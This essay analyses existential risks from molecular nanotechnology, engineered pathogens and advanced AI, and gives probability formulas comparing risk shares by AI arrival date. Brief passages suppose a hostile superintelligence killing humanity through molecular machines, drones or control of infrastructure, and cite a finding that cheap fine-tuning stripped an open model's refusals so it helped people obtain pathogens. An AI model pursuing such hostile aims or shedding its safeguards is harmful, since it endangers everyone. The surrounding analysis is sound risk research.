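Living cells already contain machines that build with molecular precision, such as ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins. The dispute is over whether engineers could do something similar with a much wider range of materials, and much faster. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces letters in which Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued about this.

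Smalley had argued that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His devices would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, as they do in enzymes and ribosomes.

Smalley then pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that biology can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that a machine using enzymes and ribosomes could build little beyond the materials of living things, while a machine that worked without water would need an unknown kind of chemistry. Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Mechanical conveyors would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If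 two molecules still gave the wrong product, designers could change the conditions or choose something else to make.

In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably. This is a better objection than the one about fingers, because Drexler's reply assumes that designers would have plenty of alternatives. A factory limited to a few reactions might make useful materials but not most industrial products or a copy of itself. Drexler had supporting calculations but no experiments that could settle how many reactions would work. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2014 and 2015 suggested that the exchange was conclusive.

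Congress asked the US National Academies to examine the question. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that molecules that arrange themselves can form materials and moderately complex devices, but that simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. If one joint in a million goes wrong, an object with a million joints has a 37% chance of being perfect, and one with ten million has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Factories remove faulty parts, and cells do something similar, but nobody had shown that artificial molecular machines could do it at the speed Drexler wanted.

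The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that building his machines would require tools that did not exist. It compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and with present-day studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space about half a century after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. The committee concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency that machines like Drexler's could reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments.

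Snodin gives a 5–25% chance that Drexler's sort of factory is feasible with the performance described above, meaning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build it, whatever the cost. He gives a 20–70% chance that the broader category of advanced nanotechnology is feasible, which includes designs that rely less on stiff mechanical parts. He calls these figures very unstable, but they are a reminder that the danger may not exist.

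### Runaway machines and cheap weapons

Drexler introduced the grey goo scenario of runaway self-copying machines in 1986, but in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) he called it an "obsolete distraction". Engineers had found that factories with fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient than free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so nobody would have a practical reason to do the difficult work of designing a runaway replicator. A nanofactory would be no more likely than a printer to move around on its own.

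This is a good argument that nobody would make grey goo by accident, but it does little to rule out someone making it on purpose. Drexler accepted that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, and a person who wanted to destroy the world would not care that a factory was more efficient. Chris Phoenix, who co-wrote the technical paper behind the article with Drexler, told Open Philanthropy that somebody would probably try to make grey goo eventually. Both men still expected other dangers to arrive first.

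The main risk among these is cheap weapons. A nanofactory could build new designs immediately from common materials, and then build more nanofactories to increase production. Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about new types of drones and about centrifuges for enriching uranium, which would make nuclear weapons harder to control. Sandberg (2014), in *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain*, dismissed grey goo and instead named "smart poisons" and extremely fast arms races.

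Bostrom expected each side in such a race to have a strong incentive to keep building weapons and to strike first. The doubling times above help explain why. If two states' factories both double every three days, a state with a month's head start has about a thousand times as much equipment as its rival. Both have an incentive to attack early, the leader before its rival catches up and the rival before the gap opens. Shortages of energy and raw materials would slow this growth considerably, but a lead of a few months could still be decisive. Drexler used the kind of reasoning that starts arms races when he told Smalley that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament.

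A war of this kind would more easily cause a global catastrophe than extinction. To kill everyone, the weapons would have to reach isolated survivors, as a self-copying machine or a very persistent poison might. Snodin finds it plausible that states would build weapons with a much higher existential risk than today's, but equally plausible that they would replace nuclear and biological weapons with more useful, less risky ones. He does not know whether the technology would be good or bad overall.

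Defence would be difficult in any case. Drexler suggested designing nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons, but this helps only if nobody can build an unrestricted one. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that inspectors would have to watch small laboratories for activity at the molecular scale. This would be about as intrusive as the monitoring needed to prevent biological attacks.

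### Why nanotechnology dropped down the lists

Nanotechnology came first in Bostrom's 2002 ranking and tied with AI in the 2008 survey, but Ord gave it no separate estimate in 2020. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours places nanotechnology below its top priorities, partly because the technology receives little investment.

Slow progress is the most obvious reason for the change. IBM researchers first arranged individual atoms with a scanning microscope in 1989, and Snodin thought in 2022 that the technique had not improved much since. He roughly guessed that scientists had come a tenth of the way to Drexler's goal in 35 years. Money had also gone elsewhere. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no focused programme to develop molecular manufacturing. Meanwhile, AI improved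 quickly and attracted much of the attention of people who worry about existential risk.

Few researchers remained to update the old estimates. Snodin thought the effective altruism movement had employed the equivalent of at most one person working half-time on the subject over the previous five years. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a 2024 review, found that older, speculative papers still dominated the literature. Nanotechnology's absence from recent surveys is therefore reasonable evidence that the danger is not close, but poor evidence of how bad it would be.

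### Molecular construction in 2025 and 2026

There are two main routes towards Drexler's goal. The "hard" route uses scanning microscopes with tips fine enough to push or pick up single atoms and molecules. The "soft" route starts with proteins and DNA that fold into useful shapes in water. Engineers would use these to make simple machines, then use those machines to make stiffer and more precise ones. Drexler prefers the soft route. The physicist Richard Jones also considers it more promising, but he told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones.

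AI has recently begun to do some of the work on the hard route. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that finds carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface, assigns each one a destination, and moves it there with a microscope tip. The system learned from earlier attempts how to adjust the voltage, current and speed. It built a pattern of molecules that gave electrons some of the properties they have in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports on work of this kind at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. According to Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, the AI there moved molecules one by one for more than 25 hours to make a single structure. That rate is very far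 from a million operations a second on each of several quadrillion devices.

At least one company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, is working directly on building with atomic precision. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's new microscope technique. The paper has 60 authors, a substantial team for a field with so little funding. One of them is Ralph Merkle, who has studied the chemistry of nanofactories for decades.

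*Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) describes how researchers on the soft route can fold DNA into programmed shapes and use AI to design new proteins. But *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that DNA structures remain hard to keep stable and to manufacture in quantity. AI can design a protein much faster than anyone could a decade ago, but a protein is still only a component. Using protein structures to position molecules for assembly may be the first real step on this route, and nobody had done it when Snodin wrote.

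Peterson and colleagues divide nanotechnology into four levels, from ordinary chemistry and nanomaterials to high-speed molecular manufacturing. They expect substantial risks only at the fourth level. Moving molecules with a microscope and folding DNA belong to the second.

### The few forecasts of its date

Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a dangerous or socially important form of advanced nanotechnology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. More than a decade has passed, but neither condition was met, so their forecast remains untested. The three other experts Open Philanthropy interviewed expected it to take longer. The economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something similar was 100 to 300 years away.

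Snodin gives the most detailed forecast. If advanced nanotechnology is feasible, his median date is 2110. He puts the chance that it arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first at 1–2%. (He defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.) For the chance that it arrives by 2040 after such AI, he multiplies three guesses:

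- a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible
- a 40% chance that it follows the AI by 2040, if both of the above hold

The result is about 3%, which brings the total to 4–5%. Snodin describes the figures as "very made up", but the method is useful because readers can replace the first guess with their own. The illustrative timelines above give machine intelligence an 80%, 55% or 20% chance of arriving by 2040. The chance that nanotechnology follows AI by 2040 is then 16%, 11% or 4%. People who expect AI soon should therefore expect nanotechnology sooner than Snodin did, even though they should think it less likely to come first.

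If advanced nanotechnology is developed without advanced AI, its arrival seems unlikely to be a surprise. Snodin expects many years of obvious work in universities and companies before anyone succeeds. Open Philanthropy's interviewees also thought a careful observer would notice dangerous progress, unless a government ran a secret project.

### Whether nanotechnology depends on AI

The case for expecting AI first is that nanotechnology is hard to engineer. If people would need most of a century to build a nanofactory without AI, and machine intelligence arrives within a few decades, AI will almost certainly come first. It could then do the remaining research much faster. This argument assumes only that developing nanotechnology without AI would be slow, not that it would be impossible.

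Better AI tools could weaken the argument by speeding up the engineering before AI becomes generally capable. AlphaFold, a specialised system that can't do most other intellectual work, made great progress on predicting how proteins fold, which had been a hard problem for decades. Snodin thinks such tools could bring surprisingly fast progress. Machines are also starting to run experiments. *Qumus* (2026) describes an AI system with a small robotic laboratory. When asked for a flake of graphene, the system can plan the work, peel thin layers from a larger piece of material, and search for a suitable flake without human help.

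*专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮* (高, 2026) reports that Song Fengqi of Nanjing University predicted an industrial wave of "atomic-level manufacturing" within ten years. Other experts at the same event thought AI could speed up trial and error. However, Song and the others were discussing better chips, surfaces and very thin materials, which could succeed commercially without leading to a nanofactory.

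The opposing case is plausible for parts of the problem, but a nanofactory needs many kinds of progress at once, including new chemistry, reliable machines, error correction and a way to make the first generation of tools. AI that could solve all of these problems would probably be close to machine intelligence already. If nanotechnology did come first, it could also make machine intelligence arrive sooner. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015) records his concern that nanotechnology would produce better computers and so speed up AI. Snodin guesses that this would happen before nanotechnology affected weapons.

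### How the order changes nanotechnology's share of the risk

A simple probability tree shows how much depends on these judgements. It branches first on whether the technology is feasible, which Snodin gives a 50% chance, and then on whether it comes before AI. His 1–2% estimate for 2040 implies a chance of about 0.2% a year, if the technology is feasible and AI has not yet arrived. The table uses this as its slow pace. The fast pace, 1% a year, assumes that narrow AI tools make success five times as likely.

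On the middle timeline, the world has an average of about 21 years without machine intelligence between now and 2100. At the slow pace, this gives nanotechnology about a 4% chance of coming first if it is feasible, or 2% overall. If AI comes first, the tree uses Snodin's estimate of a 40% chance that it leads to nanotechnology. This is probably too low for a whole century, since he meant it only for the years up to 2040.

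The last column assumes that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrives before machine intelligence. No survey supports that figure, and assuming 20% instead would double the results.

| AI timeline | Pace of nanotechnology | Arrives before AI | Arrives after AI | Existential risk from arriving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Slow | 1% | 19% | 0.1% |
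| Early | Fast | 5% | 18% | 0.5% |
| Middle | Slow | 2% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Middle | Fast | 9% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Late | Slow | 4% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Late | Fast | 15% | 12% | 1.5% |

The last row is the only one in which nanotechnology is more likely to arrive before AI than after it. It is also the hardest to believe, because AI tools that could speed up such difficult engineering fivefold would make late machine intelligence less likely. The fast pace is doubtful on the early timeline too, since the speed-up would have to begin almost at once. A separate risk from nanotechnology of a few tenths of a percent this century seems the most reasonable guess, though the risk is zero if the technology is infeasible.

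In most of the table, nanotechnology is much more likely to arrive after AI than before it, and the tree assigns no risk to the cases where it arrives after. Those cases could still be very dangerous, but if an AI with bad goals used molecular machines to kill everyone in 2060, most forecasters would count that as an AI catastrophe, and adding it under nanotechnology would count the same deaths twice.

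## How the order of arrival changes the size of each risk

The probability tree for nanotechnology included no risk after machine intelligence arrives. A full comparison has to include that period, because a safe AI might end the danger from pathogens and molecular machines, leave it unchanged, or make it worse. Which of these happens can matter more to the comparison than when AI arrives.

### The formula

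The calculation needs five numbers:

- *t*, the number of years until machine intelligence arrives
- *r*, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI before then
- *p*, the chance that the arrival itself causes an existential catastrophe
- *k*, the fraction of the other yearly risk that remains after a safe arrival
- *n*, the number of years from the arrival to the end of the period in question

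If *k* is 0, safe AI ends the other risks. If *k* is 1, they stay as they were, and a value above 1 means that AI makes them worse. The total risk then has three shares:

| Share of the total | Formula |
|---|---|
| Other catastrophes before AI arrives | 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ |
| AI | (1 − *r*)ᵗ × *p* |
| Other catastrophes after AI arrives | (1 − *r*)ᵗ × (1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *kr*)ⁿ] |

The top line is the chance of a catastrophe during the *t* years of waiting for AI. Humanity gets through those years with probability (1 − *r*)ᵗ, and only then can AI cause a catastrophe, so AI's share is *p*(1 − *r*)ᵗ. The last share is the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the arrival of AI, then suffers some other catastrophe in the remaining *n* years, when the yearly risk is *kr* instead of *r*.

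The later risks are multiplied by 1 − *p*, so they look smaller when AI is more dangerous. With the figures used below, raising *p* from 10% to 90% reduces the risk from pathogens after AI's arrival from 2.7% to 0.3%.

A timeline gives many possible arrival dates, so one works out the three shares for each year, multiplies them by the chance that AI arrives that year, and adds up the results. If AI does not arrive in the period, only the top line applies, and *t* covers the whole period.

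The formula counts AI's danger once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, supports this by arguing that humanity does not face the danger of superintelligence repeatedly, because superintelligence won't kill us if it is impossible or if we survive the transition to it. That seems right if the first safe system prevents anyone from launching a dangerous one. Otherwise, each new and more powerful system could bring its own risk. Ten launches, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, would have a combined risk of about 9.6%. The formula can use *p* for that combined risk as long as the launches come close together.

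### Engineered pathogens as an example

The table covers the next 100 years. It uses Toby Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics (1 in 30 over a century, or about 0.034% a year) and a 10% risk from AI when it arrives.

| AI arrives in | *k* | Pathogens before AI | AI | Pathogens after AI | AI's share ÷ pathogens' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 0.34% | 10.0% | 0% | 29 |
| 50 years | 0 | 1.7% | 9.8% | 0% | 6 |
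| 10 years | 0.5 | 0.34% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 6 |
| 10 years | 1 | 0.34% | 10.0% | 2.7% | 3 |
| 50 years | 1 | 1.7% | 9.8% | 1.5% | 3 |

If AI arrives in 10 years and ends the danger from pathogens, a biological catastrophe can happen only in those 10 years, and the risk from AI is about 29 times the risk from pathogens. If AI arrives and ends that danger in 50 years, the risk from pathogens is five times as high and the risk from AI hardly changes, so the ratio falls to about 6. If AI arrives in 10 years but removes none of the biological risk, pathogens contribute about 3% risk over the century and the ratio is only about 3.

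If safe AI ends the other risks, the ratio is roughly *p* divided by *rt*, so doubling the wait halves it. The ratio stays at about 3, whether the wait is 10 years or 50, if safe AI does nothing to reduce those risks. In this model, the arrival date therefore affects the comparison mostly to the extent that safe AI would reduce the other risks. Even a small remaining risk lowers the ratio substantially because it lasts so long. If AI arrives in 10 years and leaves a tenth of the biological risk in place, the ratio is 16, compared with 29 if none remains.

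These figures are only an illustration, because Ord's 1 in 30 already allows for the chance that AI arrives and changes the danger from biology. If he expected AI to end that danger halfway through the century, the whole 1 in 30 would fall in the first 50 years. The yearly rate would then be 0.068%, and the ratio of 29 would drop to about 15. But Ord put the danger from AI at 20% if it arrives, and using that figure instead of 10% would double every ratio. The yearly risk from biology will also probably rise as the tools improve, so the next ten years may be safer than the average decade.

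Here is the same calculation for the three illustrative timelines, covering the years from now to 2100:

| Timeline | AI | Pathogens if safe AI ends the risk | Ratio | Pathogens if safe AI changes nothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9.5% | 0.37% | 25 | 2.2% | 4 |
| Middle | 9.0% | 0.72% | 12 | 2.3% | 4 |
| Late | 7.9% | 1.3% | 6 | 2.3% | 3 |

AI's share is lowest on the late timeline because that timeline includes a 20% chance that AI does not arrive this century. People who disagree by decades about when AI will arrive get ratios from 6 to 25 if they think safe AI would end the danger from pathogens. They get similar ratios if they think safe AI would not change that danger.

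McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers, and the "other" group that includes nanotechnology. The total is about 8% over the century, or 0.088% a year. If AI arrives in 10 years and ends all of these risks, they contribute 0.9%, and the risk from AI is 11 times as large. If it ends none of them, they contribute 7.7%, and the risk from AI is only 1.3 times as large.

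*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that Bostrom judged the risk of remaining in a world without superintelligence to be low compared with the one-off risk from building it. The figures above are consistent with his view of the waiting period. At a combined 0.088% a year, the other risks would take more than a century to equal a 10% risk from AI, and pathogens alone would take about 280 years. Whether AI is by far the largest risk over the whole century therefore depends mostly on what happens after it arrives.

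### Why a safe superintelligence might end the other risks

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave an early argument for setting *k* near 0. A superintelligence would be better at research than any person, and perhaps than all people together, so it would quickly develop most of the technologies now foreseeable. These include molecular manufacturing, which it could use to make weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. The first superintelligence might well have no rival, and could then stop anyone who tried to use a dangerous technology.

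Bostrom also gave a reason to expect such a system to stay friendly. If its main goal is to help people, it will judge any change to that goal by whether the change would help them, so it would reject a change that made it hostile.

On this account, the superintelligence still develops dangerous technologies such as molecular machines. Humanity avoids only the period when people have such machines and nobody can reliably stop their misuse.

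The argument depends on how far ahead the first superintelligence would be. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would leave competitors far behind. If it takes several years, they may catch up before anyone can use the first system to protect the world. The argument also requires the system to serve everybody, but Bostrom warned that its creators might design it to serve only themselves. He argued that a system with friendly goals would have no reason to change them, but this doesn't show that its owners, or someone who had stolen it, couldn't change them.

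### A century of inventions in ten years

A safe AI might create many new dangers while removing old ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now.

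Progress would not speed up in proportion to research effort, because good ideas become harder to find and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Given both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They conservatively project that research effort would grow about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with human researchers.

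Some of the resulting inventions would be weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention new pathogens, molecular manufacturing, nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, and explosive or poisonous drones the size of insects. They calculate that one such drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. New technology could also make states more willing to use weapons they already have. A country with a truly effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and its rivals might attack first to avoid being left defenceless. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years.

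Suppose the 1 in 30 risk from pathogens comes from a century's worth of inventions, and that AI compresses those inventions into the ten years after it arrives. The yearly risk from pathogens is then ten times as high for those ten years and zero afterward. If AI arrives ten years from now, the formula gives a total risk from pathogens of about 3.3%, and the risk from AI is three times as large. This is almost the same result as if AI had not affected biology, even though AI has ended the danger from pathogens by 2050.

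That calculation treats each invention as a one-off risk. The EA Forum entry on state and step risks suggests that most existential risk is of this kind, because most of it is human-made and human-made risks tend to come from entering new conditions. But a dangerous invention can also begin a vulnerable period that lasts until someone develops a defence. If AI sped up both inventions and defences tenfold, each vulnerable period would be shorter, and the total risk would fall to about a tenth, provided that the yearly risk within each period stayed the same.

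Defences probably won't speed up as much as attacks at first. Protecting the public from a new pathogen could mean fitting buildings with ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air, and stockpiling protective equipment for millions of people. AI could design these things quickly, but people would still have to manufacture and install them. Governments would also have less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They don't conclude that a faster century would be more dangerous overall. Robots might eventually make the lamps and equipment as fast as AI could design them. It seems reasonable to expect *k* to be above 1 for some years after AI arrives and to fall later.

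The value of *k* probably also differs between technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in the period of rapid progress, when superintelligence could help make it safe. Pathogens are already dangerous, so they could do great harm before that help arrives.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some inventions might be so dangerous that even a very capable AI could not make them safe without large political changes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put back a ball they have drawn.

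Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world where an atomic bomb required only a piece of metal, some glass and a battery, instead of scarce plutonium or uranium. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. Millions of people would have been able to build such a bomb, and a few of them would have wanted to destroy a city.

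The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate.
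- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than an existential catastrophe, so *r* could be low even if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

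Safe AI would protect against some black balls better than others, and would probably help most with accidents caused by scientific mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked one of the reactions. A superintelligence might well have found the error. Better science would do less about a person who wants to release a pathogen, since someone would still have to catch the attacker or protect the victims. It might do nothing about two states that each gain by attacking first, because both would still have the same reason to attack even if each had an AI that served it loyally.

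Bostrom thinks that general protection against weapons anyone could make would require watching everyone in the world in real time. AI could make this practical and help enforce treaties between states. But the people who controlled such a system could use it to set up a permanent tyranny. Since that counts as an existential catastrophe, they would have reduced *k* by raising *p*.

### Many AI systems with different owners

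Bostrom's protective superintelligence has no rivals, but Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, asks what happens if many people have such systems. He argues that an AI that understands nature well enough to be extremely useful will also understand how to do enormous harm. A company can train its AI to refuse dangerous requests, but armies, open-source developers and others will want versions with fewer restrictions, and they can often make these cheaply. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for obtaining pathogens able to cause a pandemic.

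Nielsen therefore thinks that solving alignment would not make the world safe. Unless one organisation used an aligned superintelligence to achieve totalitarian dominance, others would build their own, and some of their aims would conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. If there were many AI systems and no effective government above them, AI could be "safe" in the sense that it obeyed its owners, while *k* remained high.

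McAleese expects an aligned superintelligence to prevent further catastrophes, but worries that computer hardware could become so cheap and powerful that many groups could build superintelligence at about the same time. In the worst case, anyone could build it on a personal computer, and humanity would face a high risk for as long as they could. The value of *k* therefore depends partly on how expensive superintelligence is to build.

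Nielsen thinks the best objection to his view is that institutions usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and would have superintelligence to help them. For example, countries agreed to protect the ozone layer after scientists discovered the damage. He replies that AI may advance too quickly for institutions to keep up. That is a serious problem if the first failure could kill most of humanity, because governments would have no smaller disaster to learn from.

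A superintelligence might also foresee which research would lead to a black ball and refuse to do it. This would help only if every leading system refused, including those belonging to states that wanted new weapons. Governments would probably have much more computing power than a terrorist group and could use it to find plots and design vaccines, but they would have no such advantage over another great power.

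A commenter on the EA Forum version of *ASI existential risk* gives a different reason for optimism. He expects people with an aligned superintelligence to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors in orbit around a star, within about 100 years. Settlements could then be far enough apart to easily isolate themselves from a disaster elsewhere. Such isolation is a good reason to think no pathogen could kill everyone in the distant future, but it offers little protection during the decades just after AI arrives, when nearly everyone would still live on Earth. Distance would also be less useful against a hostile AI that could travel between settlements.

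### Whether the risk will ever be very low

Setting *k* to 0 is an extreme version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The hypothesis is often attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, people often use it to argue that reducing existential risk is a better use of money than any other cause.

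In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) finds the hypothesis that existential risk will fall poorly supported. People who think the risk is high usually point to powerful new technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful still. The same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, unless there is a reason to think humanity will learn to control these technologies.

One proposed reason is that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so if all countries acted as one, the number of people whose safety each of their governments had to consider would grow no more than twentyfold. He thinks the hypothesis needs a much larger change.

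The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more developed argument that a society that spends its money well will spend a growing share on safety as it gets richer, because its people gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying. Thorstad objects that the greatest dangers come more from advances in technology than from consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people to invest more in safety as they get richer, but treat this as an opportunity that people could miss.

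Thorstad's model shows how far the risk would have to fall for the long-term argument to succeed. He assumes a 20% risk per century for two centuries and considers an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The action is worth 16 extra centuries of human life if the later risk is 0.1% per century, but only 1.6 if the later risk is 1%.

Comparing this century's risks requires much less. If safe AI cut the 0.034% yearly risk from pathogens to a tenth of that level, the remaining risk would be about 0.34% per century. That is small beside a 10% risk from AI, but if it never fell further, the chance of a catastrophe within 100,000 years would be 97%. Someone could reasonably believe that AI will make this century's biological risk fairly small and still doubt that humanity will have a very long future.

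Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the argument that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every risk, so his criticism doesn't show that *k* must be high. But if he is right that the other reasons for optimism are weak, the case for a very low *k* rests almost entirely on AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that a benign superintelligence without rivals might neutralise the other risks, but accepts that it would have to do so permanently.

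No good evidence supports any particular value of *k*. It can't be below 0 but could be well above 1, so its average is higher than one might expect. Suppose there is a 40% chance that safe AI ends the other risks, a 40% chance that it leaves them unchanged, and a 20% chance that it triples them. The average value of *k* is then 1, so the expected risk from pathogens after AI arrives is about what it would be if AI had no effect. These probabilities are invented, but they don't seem unreasonable. The ratio of 29 in the example is therefore near the top of a plausible range, and a ratio of around 3 deserves at least as much weight.

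### Catastrophes with more than one cause

A pandemic could count as either an AI catastrophe or a biological one if a hostile AI released the pathogen, or if a terrorist made it with AI's help. Suppose the published risks are 10% for AI and 3% for pathogens, and both include the same 2% chance of an attack by a person with AI's help. Adding them gives 13%, but the total is 11% because the sum counts that 2% twice.

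Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult member asking a superintelligence to design and help release an extremely deadly virus. He has in mind Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to end the world in the 1990s and, according to a historian he quotes, had enough sarin to kill over four million people. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence provides, whether people or machines use it. That is true, but a comparison of risks still needs a rule for counting such cases.

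A simple rule is to classify a catastrophe by who decided on the action that caused it. If an AI released a pathogen in pursuit of its own goals, the event belongs under *p*. If a person released it with AI's help, it belongs under the other risks, either before or after machine intelligence arrives. Anyone who instead counts every attack involving AI as an AI catastrophe will report a larger risk from AI and a smaller one from biology, even if they expect the same events.

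This rule avoids double counting, but it doesn't show how much of the risk AI is responsible for. That depends on how far the risk would fall without AI. Suppose AI's help raises the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Removing that help would cut the risk by 80%, so AI would be responsible for 80% of it. But perfect control of biological materials might prevent all of the epidemics, which would make the materials responsible for 100%. These figures add up to 180% because many of the attacks would need both AI and biological materials, so removing either would prevent them. The figures are useful for judging a particular safeguard, but they can't be treated as shares of a total.

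Blocking pathogens would probably do less to stop a hostile AI than to stop a human attacker. A terrorist who could not make a virus might have no other way to kill billions of people, but a superintelligence could use drones or, if it controlled enough robots and infrastructure, cut people off from food and power. Blocking one method would therefore reduce *p* by less than the share of AI catastrophes in which the AI would have used it.

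Smaller disasters can also contribute to an existential catastrophe, though the formula doesn't include them. McAleese thinks a war between great powers would be unlikely to end humanity by itself, but could raise the risk from AI by making it harder for countries to cooperate on safety. Early AI systems could have a similar effect. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* points out that they may change who has power and which tools people have when more capable systems arrive. If terrorists used an early system in 2032 to start a pandemic that killed 5% of humanity, the disaster could delay machine intelligence by years and leave governments either more careful or too hostile to one another to agree on precautions.

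## Whether an earlier or a later arrival lowers total risk

The calculations in the previous section treated AI as equally dangerous whenever it arrives. That is probably wrong, because people could use extra years to make AI safer, while other changes during those years could make it more dangerous. A later arrival lowers total risk if the delay reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in risk from other sources.

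### How AI's danger could change with its date

The main reason to prefer a later date is that nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese points out that a team can build a harmful superintelligence just by making it intelligent enough, while a team that wants a safe one must also solve alignment, and so has more to do in a race. He compares this with nuclear physics, where engineers built hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but still have no fusion power stations. Governments also need time to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another.

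It is hard to say how quickly extra time would reduce the danger. Safety researchers will solve the easiest problems first, which slows later progress, but their number is growing. Those who start decades early may study the wrong kind of system. Their work should become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because they will have a better idea of which methods the first one will use.

Extra time also brings more hardware. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's 2014 arguments that this is dangerous. With enough cheap chips, developers could build AI by brute force without understanding it well. A large stock of chips would also allow AI's abilities to jump as soon as someone found the right method (a "hardware overhang"), leaving people little time to respond. Small projects could compete too, and Bostrom expected them to be less careful. He was arguing for slower progress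 in hardware, but if hardware keeps improving regardless, these are also reasons to worry about delaying AI.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a more general argument for speed. It separates the danger of operating a model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends only on how far its abilities advance. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months, so it increases the danger from operating models and leaves the danger from training them unchanged. Delay therefore helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time.

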